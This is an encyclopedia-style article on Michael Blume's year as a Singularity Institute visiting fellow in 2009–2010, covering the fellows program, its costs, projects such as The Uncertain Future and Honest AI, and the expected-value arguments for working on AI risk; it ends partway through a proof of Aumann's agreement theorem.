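# Michael Blume (MBlume) as a Singularity Institute visiting fellow, 2009–2010

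## The Singularity Institute and its visiting fellows program

In 2009, Michael Blume, who wrote as MBlume on the community blog LessWrong, took a leave of absence from his doctoral studies in experimental particle physics to join the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) as a visiting fellow. The institute was a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Its visiting fellows were volunteers who lived at its expense, usually for a week to three months, while they learned about the subject and worked on its projects. Blume belonged to the first group, which gathered in Santa Clara in the summer of 2009. He was still there in the spring of 2010, when Kaj Sotala (xuenay) published an interview with him in *Travel diary, days 38-47*.

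### The institute and its aims

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. Its stated mission on tax forms was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and at first it pursued this directly. In 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language to help build such an AI, and abandoned it in 2003. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* traces how the institute then changed course. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in 2005, held its first Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference, at Stanford in 2006, and rewrote its mission in 2007 to include fostering a community of researchers. That wording was still in use in 2009. Early that year, Tyler Emerson, the executive director, left and Michael Vassar became president.

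Ben Goertzel, who advised both the Singularity Institute and Singularity University, pointed out in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that the two were not affiliated, though Ray Kurzweil had founded the university and advised the institute.

The institute used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI good enough at designing AI improves itself, each version is better at making the next improvement, and the AI becomes far more capable than humans. The outcome then depends on the AI's goals. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI that is more intelligent than humans and has goals that are reliably good for them. Making the goals reliable was the hardest part, because a goal that is safe in the first version has to survive every later rewrite. When Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's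 staff in February 2011, they said one of their main research questions was how to build an AI that keeps modifying its own source code while keeping the same overall goal.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The institute thought that an AI without Friendly goals was such a risk, and that very few people were working on it. Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a Friendly AI would do enormous good if somebody could build it first, but he doubted that the institute's work would help. Goertzel, who had been its director of research, rejected its view of the danger.

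### Why LessWrong

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, seeding it with his posts from an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. The site was about human reasoning and how it goes wrong, and it banned discussion of AI for its first months. The Singularity Institute nevertheless looked there for people to work on AI risk.

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, explained the connection in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011). He argued that nobody can run an intelligence explosion a dozen times and learn from the failures, so people have to get the predictions right before any experiment, on a subject where ordinary biases are strong. On this view, anyone who wanted to work on the problem first needed unusually good judgment, and a blog that attracted people who cared about good judgment was also a source of candidates.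 A commenter in a LessWrong thread about whether the institute's work was rigorous enough said that recruitment was part of the plan for Yudkowsky's years of blogging. The institute's own list of accomplishments for 2009, which Timelines quotes, openly described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and added that many visiting fellows had first found the institute there.

### The first summer

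The institute had run a summer intern program in 2008, as Brandon Reinhart noted in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings. The 2009 program began that spring with a LessWrong post, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*. It offered a summer in the Bay Area working on projects "with similar others", with some possibility of staying on. The institute said it was still brainstorming and seeing who was out there, although a summer project now looked likely. Applicants wrote to Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the institute, who screened them first. Because the matter was urgent, the post was exempt from the site's ban on AI talk.

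Fifteen LessWrong readers came to the program, which started in June 2009 in what Salamon later described as a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and projects for reducing existential risk. Not everyone stayed the whole summer; a software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of vacation there. Some of the group called themselves interns, and the name "visiting fellow" seems to have become standard only gradually.

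Reinhart described a program in which graduate and undergraduate students in AI-related disciplines prepared talks and papers. That description is narrower than what the institute was asking for by the end of the year.

### The calls of December 2009 and May 2010

In December 2009, Salamon announced in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that the program would continue all year. Fellows could now apply at any time, rather than arrive together for a summer. They could join whatever was going on and think about what to do with their careers. The institute paid for room and board, and for airfare if needed, but gave no other stipend.

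The projects open to fellows included research on decision theory and on what Salamon called "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", papers meant to start an academic literature on AI risk, popular writing and videos, the LessWrong wiki, and a forecasting website called The Uncertain Future. A commenter under *SIAI—An Examination* described the institute's own work on AI theory, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, as a separate "box" from the fellows program and the Summit.

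Salamon looked for three things in every applicant: the ability to get things done, a serious aspiration to rationality, and a passion for reducing existential risk. She also listed many optional strengths, including brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, management experience, a legal background, web design, non-AI software skills, sales-minded writing, extraversion, and reliability with mundane tasks. The last was "cognitive diversity", by which she meant any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help a person notice what the others had missed. The list seems meant for a young organization that had plenty of theorists but lacked most other kinds of staff.

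Applicants sent one email explaining why they were interested and what skills they had, with some evidence of those skills. A résumé was optional. The institute then decided whether to ask for more information. At least nineteen people applied.

Salamon spent a good part of the call on people who would not apply because they feared they weren't good enough. She wrote that more than one capable person had never contacted the institute for this reason, and she asked readers to leave it to the institute to say no. Commenters described the same fear. The Swedish developer had worried beforehand about lacking the talent to contribute, and regretted having lurked for so long. Several others blamed a document Yudkowsky had written around 2002 about who could program a Friendly AI. Its standards were so high that they concluded the institute had use only for geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky replied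 that the document described the final programming team, not everyone who might work for the institute, and that it needed updating. Fellows also did not have to share the institute's opinions. The developer advised that motivation and interest mattered most, and said that people in the house would argue through any disagreements at length.

A second call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), followed on May 19, 2010, with Salamon again taking the applications. It was a last-minute appeal for that summer, but people could also apply for the autumn and beyond. The terms were the same, except that Salamon now specified a stay of one week to three months. The limit was not strict in practice, since Blume had by then been around for most of a year. The summer fellows would also help with the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August. Applicants sent a résumé or something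 similar and a few sentences on why they were applying.

The list of traits had changed slightly. Salamon now began with start-up experience, or some other sign that a person could "walk into an unstructured environment" and create useful projects there. She also wanted people who could build a community, people looking for a long-term career that might reduce existential risk, and people with high analytic intelligence or "a tendency to win math competitions". A commenter who had taught high school students objected to the competition criterion because, in their experience, students who were good at competitions and little else often tackled only the problems they were confident of solving, and adapted badly to unfamiliar ones. The concern was fair, since the program's problems were mostly unfamiliar, but competition success was only one of many ways to qualify. Other readers questioned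 whether the institute could know that it was improving the future at all. Many others simply wrote "email sent", and received upvotes.

### Freedom and points

The house had little fixed schedule. Sotala, who had arrived in early April 2010, described the program to Blume as slightly unstructured, "with people basically being free to do whatever they want". Some fellows had trouble adapting to this, including Sotala, who came to prefer it. The lack of structure helps explain Salamon's interest that May in people who could start things for themselves, because a fellow who waited for instructions could easily have gone the whole stay without any.

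That spring the fellows began using a points system. Blume said in the interview that fellows still picked their own projects, and the points gave them a rough guide to which ones would be most valuable. He thought the system was "pretty nifty" but had not used it, since he was working on something more structured at the time.

### What it cost

The best figures for the program come from Karnofsky's notes of February 2011, when it cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year at that rate. The institute had four full-time employees and spent roughly $500,000 a year, so the program would have accounted for more than a third of its spending. The staff told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself" through donations, and that its main use had been to bring interesting people into contact with the institute for a few months.

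The notes appear to contradict themselves on who received money. In one line, all fellows and Jasen Murray, who ran the program, receive room, board and $1,500 a month. Two sentences later, only "Peter, Steve and Jasen" receive the $1,500, and everyone else gets just room and board. Peter is Peter de Blanc and Steve is Steve Rayhawk, who were both doing research for the institute. The second version is almost certainly right for visiting fellows. It agrees with the terms Salamon had advertised, and it looks like a correction, because Murray and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, went over the notes before publication, and Karnofsky put some of their changes straight into the text. "Fellows" in the first line may also have meant research fellows, which was de Blanc's title. Either way, three payments of $1,500 come to $4,500, which leaves around $10,500 a month for housing, food and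 other expenses.

These were rough estimates from a conversation, made after the program had left Santa Clara, so they may not fit Blume's time there well. The only figures for the first year cover the whole institute. It took in $631,794 in 2009, according to Willey, and reported a theft of $118,803, which it discovered that November.

### The move to Berkeley and the end of the program

In the autumn of 2010 the institute began moving the program to Berkeley, in search of a larger and more permanent home, and planned to leave the Santa Clara house after November. Finding one took time. A traveler hoping to visit in January 2011 asked on LessWrong, *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, and was told that the fellows had temporary arrangements for now and that visitors should contact Murray.

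Murray said in a comment added to Karnofsky's notes that the "current incarnation" of the program would end at the end of March 2011. The fellows had chosen projects and picked up skills along the way, but the program's replacement was a course devoted entirely to training. The announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), described ten weeks of activities to teach mental skills, such as betting at the right odds and taking account of what other people know. The course would also include mindfulness meditation and "Rejection Therapy", the practice of making requests that one knows will be refused. A participant's blog post, *The first four days* (2011), shows that sessions were under way by the second week of June.

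The institute also held a one-week version for people who could not spare the summer. *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), which announced it, already referred to "the old visiting fellows program", though the name remained in use for a while. Muehlhauser, who moved to the Bay Area in April 2011, reported starting as an unpaid visiting fellow and said that Murray ran the program until resigning at the end of that summer. Muehlhauser had nearly not applied, out of the same modesty that Salamon had complained of in 2009, and did so only after another volunteer made the case over Skype.

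By the end of 2011 the institute was planning to hand most of its rationality training to a separate organization, which became the Center for Applied Rationality. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that spring it turned towards mathematical research on Friendly AI. The two organizations later ran a yearly MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which by 2019 was a two-week retreat for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers. In 2024, according to Timelines, MIRI focused its public communications on persuading the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, and set up a small team to research the technical side of AI regulation.

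## How Blume joined, and what the fellows worked on

### From physics to Santa Clara

According to the institute's web page about the 2009 visiting fellows, Blume had a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of California, Irvine, and was doing his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Sotala, writing as xuenay, quoted this description at the start of the interview. Blume called it fairly accurate, except that by the spring of 2010 he was no longer really a doctoral student.

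Blume found the institute through reddit, which he learned of from the webcomic XKCD. Reddit users were linking to Yudkowsky's articles on Overcoming Bias, and Blume read them because they were about human thinking and recommended them to friends. He was only vaguely aware that Yudkowsky was also an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute. When LessWrong opened, Blume began posting there, mostly questions, such as how to raise rationalist children and how honest to be with people who wish you harm. He became, as he put it, "a fairly highly ranked author on the site".

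LessWrong readers had started organizing meetups, and Salamon proposed one in Santa Barbara when she and Steve Rayhawk were passing through. She was fairly new to the staff, and at the opening of that year's Singularity Summit a host introduced her as one of the latest additions to the institute's researchers, according to the transcript *anna salamon*. The day after the meetup, she talked with Blume about existential risk and how much even a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe would be worth. Blume asked the graduate physics office for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara to help for the summer.

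The program started about four months after LessWrong opened, so Blume can't have taken much longer than that to get from his first post there to the house in Santa Clara. He did not mention the institute's call for volunteers that spring, or any application. He said he went to the meetup because of the blog and left physics because of his conversation with Salamon.

### Who was there

Public sources name only some of the fifteen LessWrong readers who came that summer. Besides Blume, two described their stay in LessWrong comments that December: Henrik Jonsson, the software developer from Sweden, and Steven Kaas, who had come as an intern. Andrew Hay was probably in the group too, having worked on a paper with Blume and Kaas over the summer. Blume also mentioned a Justin, without a surname, who was there when Blume arrived.

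Jonsson worked on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, so both were close to the program, though it's unclear whether they were visiting fellows that summer. Two more commenters had been around in both 2008 and 2009, one of them as a repeat visitor in the second year, so not everyone in the group was new.

Labels on the institute's papers are poor evidence of who attended. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) lists its author, Shulman, as a "MIRI Visiting Fellow". *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) gives Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson the same label. The institute was not yet called MIRI, so the wording comes from later copies, and it gives no dates. Nelson was certainly in Santa Clara in the spring of 2010, when Blume was working with him.

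Others appear in the record only later. Sotala arrived in April 2010, and Louie Helm was taking over some of Blume's technical duties around then. A LessWrong reader who stayed for two weeks reported meeting Salamon, Sotala, Tarleton, Blume and a writer who used the name Alicorn both on the site and at the house. Because Sotala was there, the visit must have been in April 2010 or later, so it doesn't show whether Alicorn took part in the first summer.

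### Research papers

Blume tried several roles at the institute to see where he could contribute most, starting with research. Over the summer he "kibitzed" on a paper with Kaas and Hay, which suggests that he advised and helped rather than led the work. He learned some economics and did some mathematical modeling, then decided not to specialize in writing papers because people like Kaas were much more productive at it. Kaas's own account fits this. Kaas initially doubted being able to contribute, but enjoyed the summer, went back to the house as a volunteer, and by December was mostly writing, including academic papers.

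Blume did not name the paper. The most likely candidate is one that Kaas and colleagues wrote in 2010. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites it together with work by the economist Robin Hanson as a general look at the economic effects of digital minds that can be copied. A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether programmed from scratch or copied from a human brain. The author, subject and date all match what Blume described, but the link is an inference. Kaas also co-wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists under 2010. Judging by its title, that paper is about the danger in general, so it is a weaker match for the economics Blume remembered.

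Several people around the institute were interested in copyable minds. The basic economic argument starts with the cost of producing a worker. Raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, by the estimate Sotala used, and people typically need two or even three decades before they can do productive work. Copying a digital mind is very quick and costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it. If a copy can earn a wage *w* and its hardware rents for *r*, somebody can profit by making another copy as long as *w* is higher than *r*. Each new copy competes with the existing ones for work, which lowers *w*, and for computers, which raises *r*. The copying stops when *w* = *r*, and each digital worker then earns just enough to pay for its own hardware. Humans who want the same jobs have to match that wage, which could be far below what a human needs to live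 on.

Shulman's paper builds on this result and on the prediction, also from standard economic models, that such an economy might double in size every few weeks or less. Its subject is which digital minds would win the competition. When everyone earns bare subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage lets one group outbid the others for computers. One such advantage would come from saving a worker's state when it is rested, copying it for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. But it requires copies willing to be deleted, and a copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. So the market would favor what Shulman called superorganisms, groups of related copies who sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

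Shulman thought a superorganism could staff an army and a police force with copies whose loyalty never drifts, which could make it easier for minds with bad values to take over the world. He thought the same reliability could also let rival powers trust joint teams of inspectors, and so enforce treaties that nobody can enforce now. The argument depends heavily on an unregulated and very competitive market. A government could ban the practice, but Shulman expected its country to fall behind those that allowed it.

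### The Uncertain Future

Jonsson's largest software project that summer seems to have been The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website that helps people estimate when AI at about the human level or above might arrive. Jonsson described continuing the project rather than starting it. This fits the dates, since Rayhawk and colleagues presented it at a philosophy and computing conference in Bellaterra, Spain, on July 2–4, 2009, only weeks after the fellows began to arrive.

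Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to replace the usual way of writing about the future of AI, in which a futurist tells one detailed story. Psychologists had found that even experts put too much confidence in scenarios that are specific and easy to picture. Extending a trend line can also mislead, because the conditions that produced the trend may change. They cited Kurzweil as an example of the usual approach, since he had given date ranges for future developments in AI without saying how probable the ranges were.

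The website divides the question into parts that a person can think about separately. These include how long Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, will continue, and how much computing power it would take to model a human brain. They also include events that people tend to leave out, such as a nuclear war that disrupts research, or a way of raising human intelligence that speeds research up. For each part, the user draws a probability distribution with a mouse, showing how likely they think each value is instead of giving a single best guess. Each entry has a list of relevant experts' opinions next to it, so someone who knows nothing about nuclear risk can adopt the experts' estimate and concentrate on a subject they know better.

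The software then combines the answers using a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net shows which variables affect which others, with probabilities for each effect. In the continuous-time kind, a variable can change at any moment. In a much simplified example, a user's answers might imply a 60% chance that computers will be powerful enough by 2040, and a 20% chance that a disaster will have stopped research by then. If the two are independent, the chance that the computers are ready and research is still going on is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. A similar calculation for every year, with all the variables included, gives a curve showing how likely strong AI is by each date.

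Many users found that the future they thought of as the main one had less than half of their total probability. The arithmetic makes this almost unavoidable. If a story has four independent steps and each has a 70% chance of going as expected, the whole story has only a 24% chance. Two people who disagree about AI can also compare their separate answers to find the one that causes the disagreement.

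Rayhawk and colleagues planned to use the model to make forecasts from experts' impressions, and as a teaching tool that showed users what their own beliefs implied. The second use seems sounder, because users could change the numbers but not the designers' assumptions about what affects what, and errors in those assumptions can make a forecast badly wrong. The designers called the site an early trial with many simplifications and hoped to build a platform where other people could add variables and data.

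Blume did not mention working on the website, but it stayed in use. A visiting fellow who came for a month in the summer of 2010 wrote up the experience as a list of questions and answers. To the question of whether the singularity was near, the fellow replied that nobody knew, and sent readers to a website, almost certainly this one, to work out their own probabilities.

### Technical support

Blume's next role suited him better. He had always liked computers, and he ended up with many of the technical jobs in the house. He set up a private copy of LessWrong where the fellows could discuss their projects, since anyone could read the public site. He then built a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that let people working elsewhere use the house's network. The house also had a library, which Kaas thought the institute should have advertised to applicants. Blume discussed a catalogue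 of it in comments on LessWrong on December 5, 2009.

When Sotala arrived, Blume was still the system administrator, but most of the remaining work was maintenance, and he was handing some of it to Helm. He expected to have less to do in that role.

This kind of work was normal for fellows. Jonsson had worked on the Singularity Summit website, The Uncertain Future and the papers, and had read a great deal and joined long discussions of decision theory. Some of Jonsson's projects were finished by the end of the five weeks, and others were still going in December. The fellow from the summer of 2010 compared the institute to a start-up with little money and few permanent staff. That fellow spent much of the month on whatever needed doing that day, including teaching someone to program in C, helping with an application to the National Science Foundation, proofreading, and preparing for the Summit.

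That fellow also drafted a paper on Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control things. For example, a central bank might notice that unemployment is low when inflation is high, raise inflation to create jobs, and find that the connection has disappeared. In the draft, the fellow argued that AIs face a version of this problem, and that it gets worse as they become more powerful. So a month in the program could include both original research and proofreading, and Blume's mix of modeling and system administration was not unusual.

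### Honest AI

By the spring of 2010 Blume was working as a temporary intern at Honest AI, a start-up that Nelson was building. It was a website that would show excerpts from reviews for and against popular science books and try to highlight the most persuasive ones on each side. Blume hoped that showing people good arguments would make them more rational and help them educate themselves.

Sotala asked how this differed from Amazon, which already showed the favorable and unfavorable reviews that customers found most useful. Blume answered that those were reviews by ordinary users, and that when Amazon quoted newspapers it quoted only praise. Honest AI would use professional reviews of both kinds, which he expected to be better than most of Amazon's. If a respected science writer had argued in the *New York Times* that a book's thesis was bogus, he wanted readers to see that first.

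The start-up consisted of Nelson and Blume with their laptops in a sunroom. They wrote the site mostly in Python, using Django, a set of ready-made components for building websites, and ran it on Google's servers. Nelson wrote the part that searched the internet for reviews and stored them in a database. Blume designed the part visitors saw, which displayed the reviews and let people leave comments. On the day of the interview, he was looking for the requests that used the most time and computing resources so he could speed them up, with more efficient code or by storing results for reuse. A demonstration version was already online.

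Blume did not explain how the site would decide which reviews were most persuasive, which was probably the hardest part of the idea. A persuasive review can be wrong, and a reader who needs a review to judge a book may not be able to judge the review. Showing opposing arguments next to each other only partly solves this problem.

The internship also gave Blume experience in web development, and Nelson was helping him look for a permanent programming job in Silicon Valley. He wanted the job so that he could support the institute. He told xuenay that "we can always use money", and thought that with a steady income he could probably pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

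The sum seems realistic. In December 2009, a LessWrong reader who was thinking of applying guessed that a fellow cost the institute about $1,000 a month. At that rate, two or three interns would cost $24,000 to $36,000 a year, a large but feasible share of a new programmer's pay. The plan also followed from what Blume had learned over the summer. If other people were much better than he was at writing papers, he could do more for research by paying their living costs than by writing himself.

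The reader who visited for two weeks had a similar plan, which was to succeed in whichever field was most enjoyable and give some of the money to reducing existential risk. Blume's plan was more definite, because he had chosen the work and knew what the money would buy, but in the spring of 2010 he was still looking for a job.

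## Blume's reasons and views on the program's purpose

Blume went into physics because he valued knowledge for its own sake. In the spring of 2010 he told xuenay that he still found this ideal beautiful, but that other things had to come first. He had left the doctorate because, on reflection, physics did not look like the best way to reduce existential risk. An argument Salamon made when they talked after the Santa Barbara meetup had persuaded him.

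### One chance in a thousand

As Blume remembered it, Salamon said that with billions of lives at stake, "even having a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome" amounted to saving millions of people for sure. The argument has three premises:

- A disaster on this scale would kill everyone alive, which in 2009 meant about 6.8 billion people.
- One more person working on the problem has a one in a thousand chance of preventing it.
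- A gamble is worth as much as its expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The calculation is then

0.001 × 6.8 billion + 0.999 × 0 = 6.8 million lives.

If that is right, hardly any other career comes close. The sum even leaves out everybody who would be born later.

If the chance is one in a billion, the same calculation gives about seven lives. Saving seven people is still good, but it's no longer an obvious reason to leave a doctorate, since a physician or a generous donor might save as many. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, and nobody has statistics on how often one volunteer prevents human extinction. Intuition doesn't help much either, because one in a thousand and one in a billion both feel "very unlikely". The word "even" suggests that Salamon meant one in a thousand as a deliberately cautious figure,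 but Blume did not say what it was based on.

Salamon gave numerical estimates in October 2009, a few months after Blume moved to Santa Clara. The program in *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) lists her closing talk as "How much it matters to know what matters", a "back of the envelope calculation". *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a LessWrong post inspired by the talk, repeats her figures. She gave an 80% chance that somebody eventually builds advanced AI before humanity dies of something else, an 80% chance that such an AI kills everyone if it has no safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage to build safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work makes the difference. The product is 7.7%, which the post gives as 7%. With seven billion people alive, that is roughly 500 million expected lives saved.

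According to the LessWrong post, the 7% was the chance that work already under way would save the world. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live from the summit, guessed that it was the chance of the world ending, and found the exercise a little absurd.

The talk makes the figure of one in a thousand look less arbitrary. If all current work had a 7.7% chance of success, and 77 people contributed to it equally, each would account for one chance in a thousand. The field plausibly had dozens of people in 2009. But this is an average, and Blume needed to know what one extra person would add, which is usually less. A commenter under the LessWrong post similarly said that the important figure for a decision was the marginal difference one's own actions could make.

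The four inputs were also guesses. One commenter called a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" entirely devoid of content, and would have trusted a rough comparison with similar cases more than a chain of invented numbers. Another pointed out that the figure came from Salamon and wasn't made up for the post, though that doesn't make it more reliable.

The same disagreement came up in a late 2010 LessWrong discussion, *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*. The post argued that there was no good reason to expect progress on Friendly AI because nobody had broken the problem into concrete tasks. One commenter replied that nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1939, yet six years later atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so even a small chance of useful work was worth taking. Another answered that importance can't stand in for a chance of success, because otherwise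 "praying to Zeus would look even more attractive than developing FAI". The comparison is rude, but it identifies a real fault, because if any nonzero probability is enough, the argument recommends anything that somebody says might save the world.

Karnofsky turned this worry into mathematics on GiveWell's blog in August 2011, in a case against taking expected-value estimates literally. His complaint was that the usual method has no penalty for ignorance: a wild guess at a huge benefit beats a careful measurement of a moderate one. His remedy was to treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. Suppose that the good done by different projects follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that somebody estimates a project's value at *X*, with a typical error of *s*. Bayes' rule then gives an adjusted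 value of

*X* / (1 + *s*²).

A precise estimate has a small *s* and hardly changes. In a rough guess, the error may be as large as the estimate, so *s* = *X*. An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. Past a certain point, a larger claim with equally poor support should make a person expect less from the project.

This result depends heavily on using a bell curve as the prior, which gives enormous effects almost no probability. If a few projects do thousands of times more good than the typical one, as a few scientific discoveries arguably have, the prior should have a longer tail, and a large estimate will shrink much less. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore shows that 6.8 million is an input to the decision and that a person still has to ask how good the evidence for it is, but it doesn't show that Salamon was wrong.

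"Changing the outcome" could also mean making it worse. If Blume had one chance in a thousand of preventing a disaster and nine in ten thousand of causing one, the net benefit would fall from 6.8 million lives to 680,000, and could easily become negative. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* describes one way he might do harm. Its writer thought AI was more likely to come from messy experimentation (60%) than from a clean theory (20%). The institute was preparing for the clean kind and, in the writer's view, discouraging work on the messy kind, so supporting it might do harm in the more likely case. Commenters disputed this, partly because most academics were already working on messy AI. Salamon herself warned a prospective applicant, in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, that for people who reason as badly as most of the population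 does, acting on conclusions about remote matters can make their actions worse.

The remaining premise is that a gamble is worth its expected value. Given a choice between saving one million people for certain and taking a one in 1,000 chance of saving all 6.8 billion, many people would take the certain million, even though the gamble has nearly seven times the expected value. It isn't clear that they would be making a mistake. The usual defense of expected value is that luck averages out over many separate bets, which doesn't apply here because humanity can only go extinct once. A better defense is to consider the group as a whole. A society might gladly pay for a 7.7% chance of averting extinction, and it can only get one if 77 people each accept a tiny share of that chance. On this view, Blume's chance was like a vote, which hardly ever decides an election but still contributes to the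 result.

The argument also gives little help in deciding where to go. One commenter built a calculator with Salamon's numbers and found huge returns from almost any research on existential risk. The commenter did see one advantage in AI, since a successful AI would deal with the other risks too.

### Two ways to delegate

Blume thought existential risks were so hard a problem that every available strategy involved "delegating the problem in one way or another". Yudkowsky wanted to delegate it to a smarter being that humans would create, and Blume hoped he would succeed. The alternative was to delegate it to a large, connected community of smart, rational and capable people who would keep attacking the problem and find solutions nobody had thought of yet. Blume said that one of the program's main goals "is and should be to seed that community".

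Blume agreed with Vassar, the institute's president, who compared the house to a university. A university doesn't need each student to make a discovery. Blume thought the house was mainly there to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of the risks.

"All the strategies" is too strong. A government that restricts a dangerous line of research, or a laboratory that improves its security, acts on a risk directly. Building a Friendly AI also leaves the hardest part to people, who have to get its goals right before it can take over anything. Delegating to a community has a different weakness, which is that the community can delegate too. If each member only recruits and trains the next, the group grows without making progress on the problem. Recruiting multiplies the work that people do on the problem itself, so it's worth a lot, but only if some of them are doing that work.

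Still, for people as uncertain as these were, a community has one clear advantage over an AI design. Its members can change course if they realize they were wrong about messy and clean AI, whereas a design commits its builders to a particular theory. Salamon relied on something like this when she asked everyone serious about existential risk to email her, even people who could not come. In her experience, people chose much better ways to reduce the risks when they talked the choice over with others.

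Blume judged that "by and large" the program did well at seeding the community, but he wanted to improve it in a few areas. He wanted specific, technical knowledge of what makes humans most effective, including intelligence amplification (raising human intelligence by technology or other methods), and better ways of communicating knowledge. Above all, he wanted better ways of helping people become more disciplined, organized and productive. He gave no measure of success, such as how many former fellows still worked on the problem, and he was hardly a neutral judge after most of a year in the house. The institute did move in the direction he wanted, replacing the program in 2011 with courses in these skills.

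His list doesn't include research on Friendly AI, which some people thought the program also lacked. In the discussion under *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*, a former visiting fellow recalled trying to push others towards it and mostly hearing that "we should leave all thinking about Friendliness to Eliezer". The former fellow admitted that they had perhaps pushed less loudly than it had seemed at the time. One reader found the story disturbing, though expected, and asked why the institute wasn't using the program to strengthen this research.

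The complaint was a reply to Will Newsome, who reported that people around the program were by then working on Friendliness. They had lists of hundreds of problems and were starting to combine them into a roadmap. They had published none of it, partly because outsiders might mistake the fellows' output for the institute's. So the neglect was probably real for a time, though it is uncertain whether it covered Blume's first summer. Even on paper it was not total, because the December 2009 call invited papers on which kinds of goals easily arise in an AI and what share of them would be foreign to human values, which is a large part of the case for Friendly AI.

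A harsher critic, commenting under the December 2009 call itself, had found it backwards that an institute trying to build a Friendly AI spent so much time on the risks and benefits of something that didn't exist. The commenter thought the institute should recruit from Google, Intel, IBM and the American defense research agency DARPA instead of from amateurs on a blog.

Yudkowsky answered that building a Friendly AI first was "my end of the problem". He said Google was "not nearly high-end enough" for the very small group he had in mind. He was looking for winners of mathematical and programming olympiads and other kinds of young superstars. The professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he could only look for talent and speed of learning. He thought that rushing to write code had taught many people that they didn't know which code to write, but had not produced anyone who knew.

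The critic then asked to see the mathematics of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. Yudkowsky said he had worked on something related that summer, but that finishing a book on rationality mattered more to him than writing up the theory for publication. The critic concluded that there was no mathematics. Another commenter said, more politely, that unpublished work doesn't count in academic research.

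Yudkowsky's reply contains the same split that Blume described a few months later. Yudkowsky was happy for the rest of the institute to publish papers, but thought the people working directly on Friendly AI should deal "with reality rather than appearances". Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that Salamon and others who worked in Vassar's way were better at cooperating than he was, and could work with a much wider range of people. On this account, the fellows left Friendly AI to Yudkowsky because the institute had divided the work that way, and his answer to the critic amounts to a defense of that arrangement. The defense is weak on one point, because a program that collected dozens of able people and kept nearly all of them away from the central problem would have had trouble finding out which of them could help with it.

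The institute later addressed some of the criticism. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), a fundraising appeal, counted seven research papers since the start of 2010, including the one on timeless decision theory. But in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, a staff member who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 conceded that the institute still hadn't explained much of its technical research agenda, and argued that much of it should stay secret. By October 2013, Yudkowsky wanted to separate research from community building completely. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he planned to hold research workshops on Friendly AI and leave community growth to the Center for Applied Rationality as far as possible.

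### A 60% chance of extinction

When Sotala asked about humanity's chances, Blume said it was "a good place for aumanncy" and gave the opinion of "folks smarter than me", who he said seemed to think the chance of extinction was quite high, "something like 60%".

The joke refers to a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly by Bayes' rule as they learn different things. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, so the two people can't agree to disagree. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

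To prove this, let *A* be the event and let *M* be everything the two have not ruled out as a matter of common knowledge. The first person's possible states of information divide *M* into separate pieces. That person must give *A* the same probability, *q*₁, in each piece, or else the number would not be common knowledge. The probability of *A* in *M* as a whole is therefore also *q*₁. The second person's information divides *M* differently, but by the same reasoning the probability of *A* in *M* is *q*₂. Both use the same prior, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

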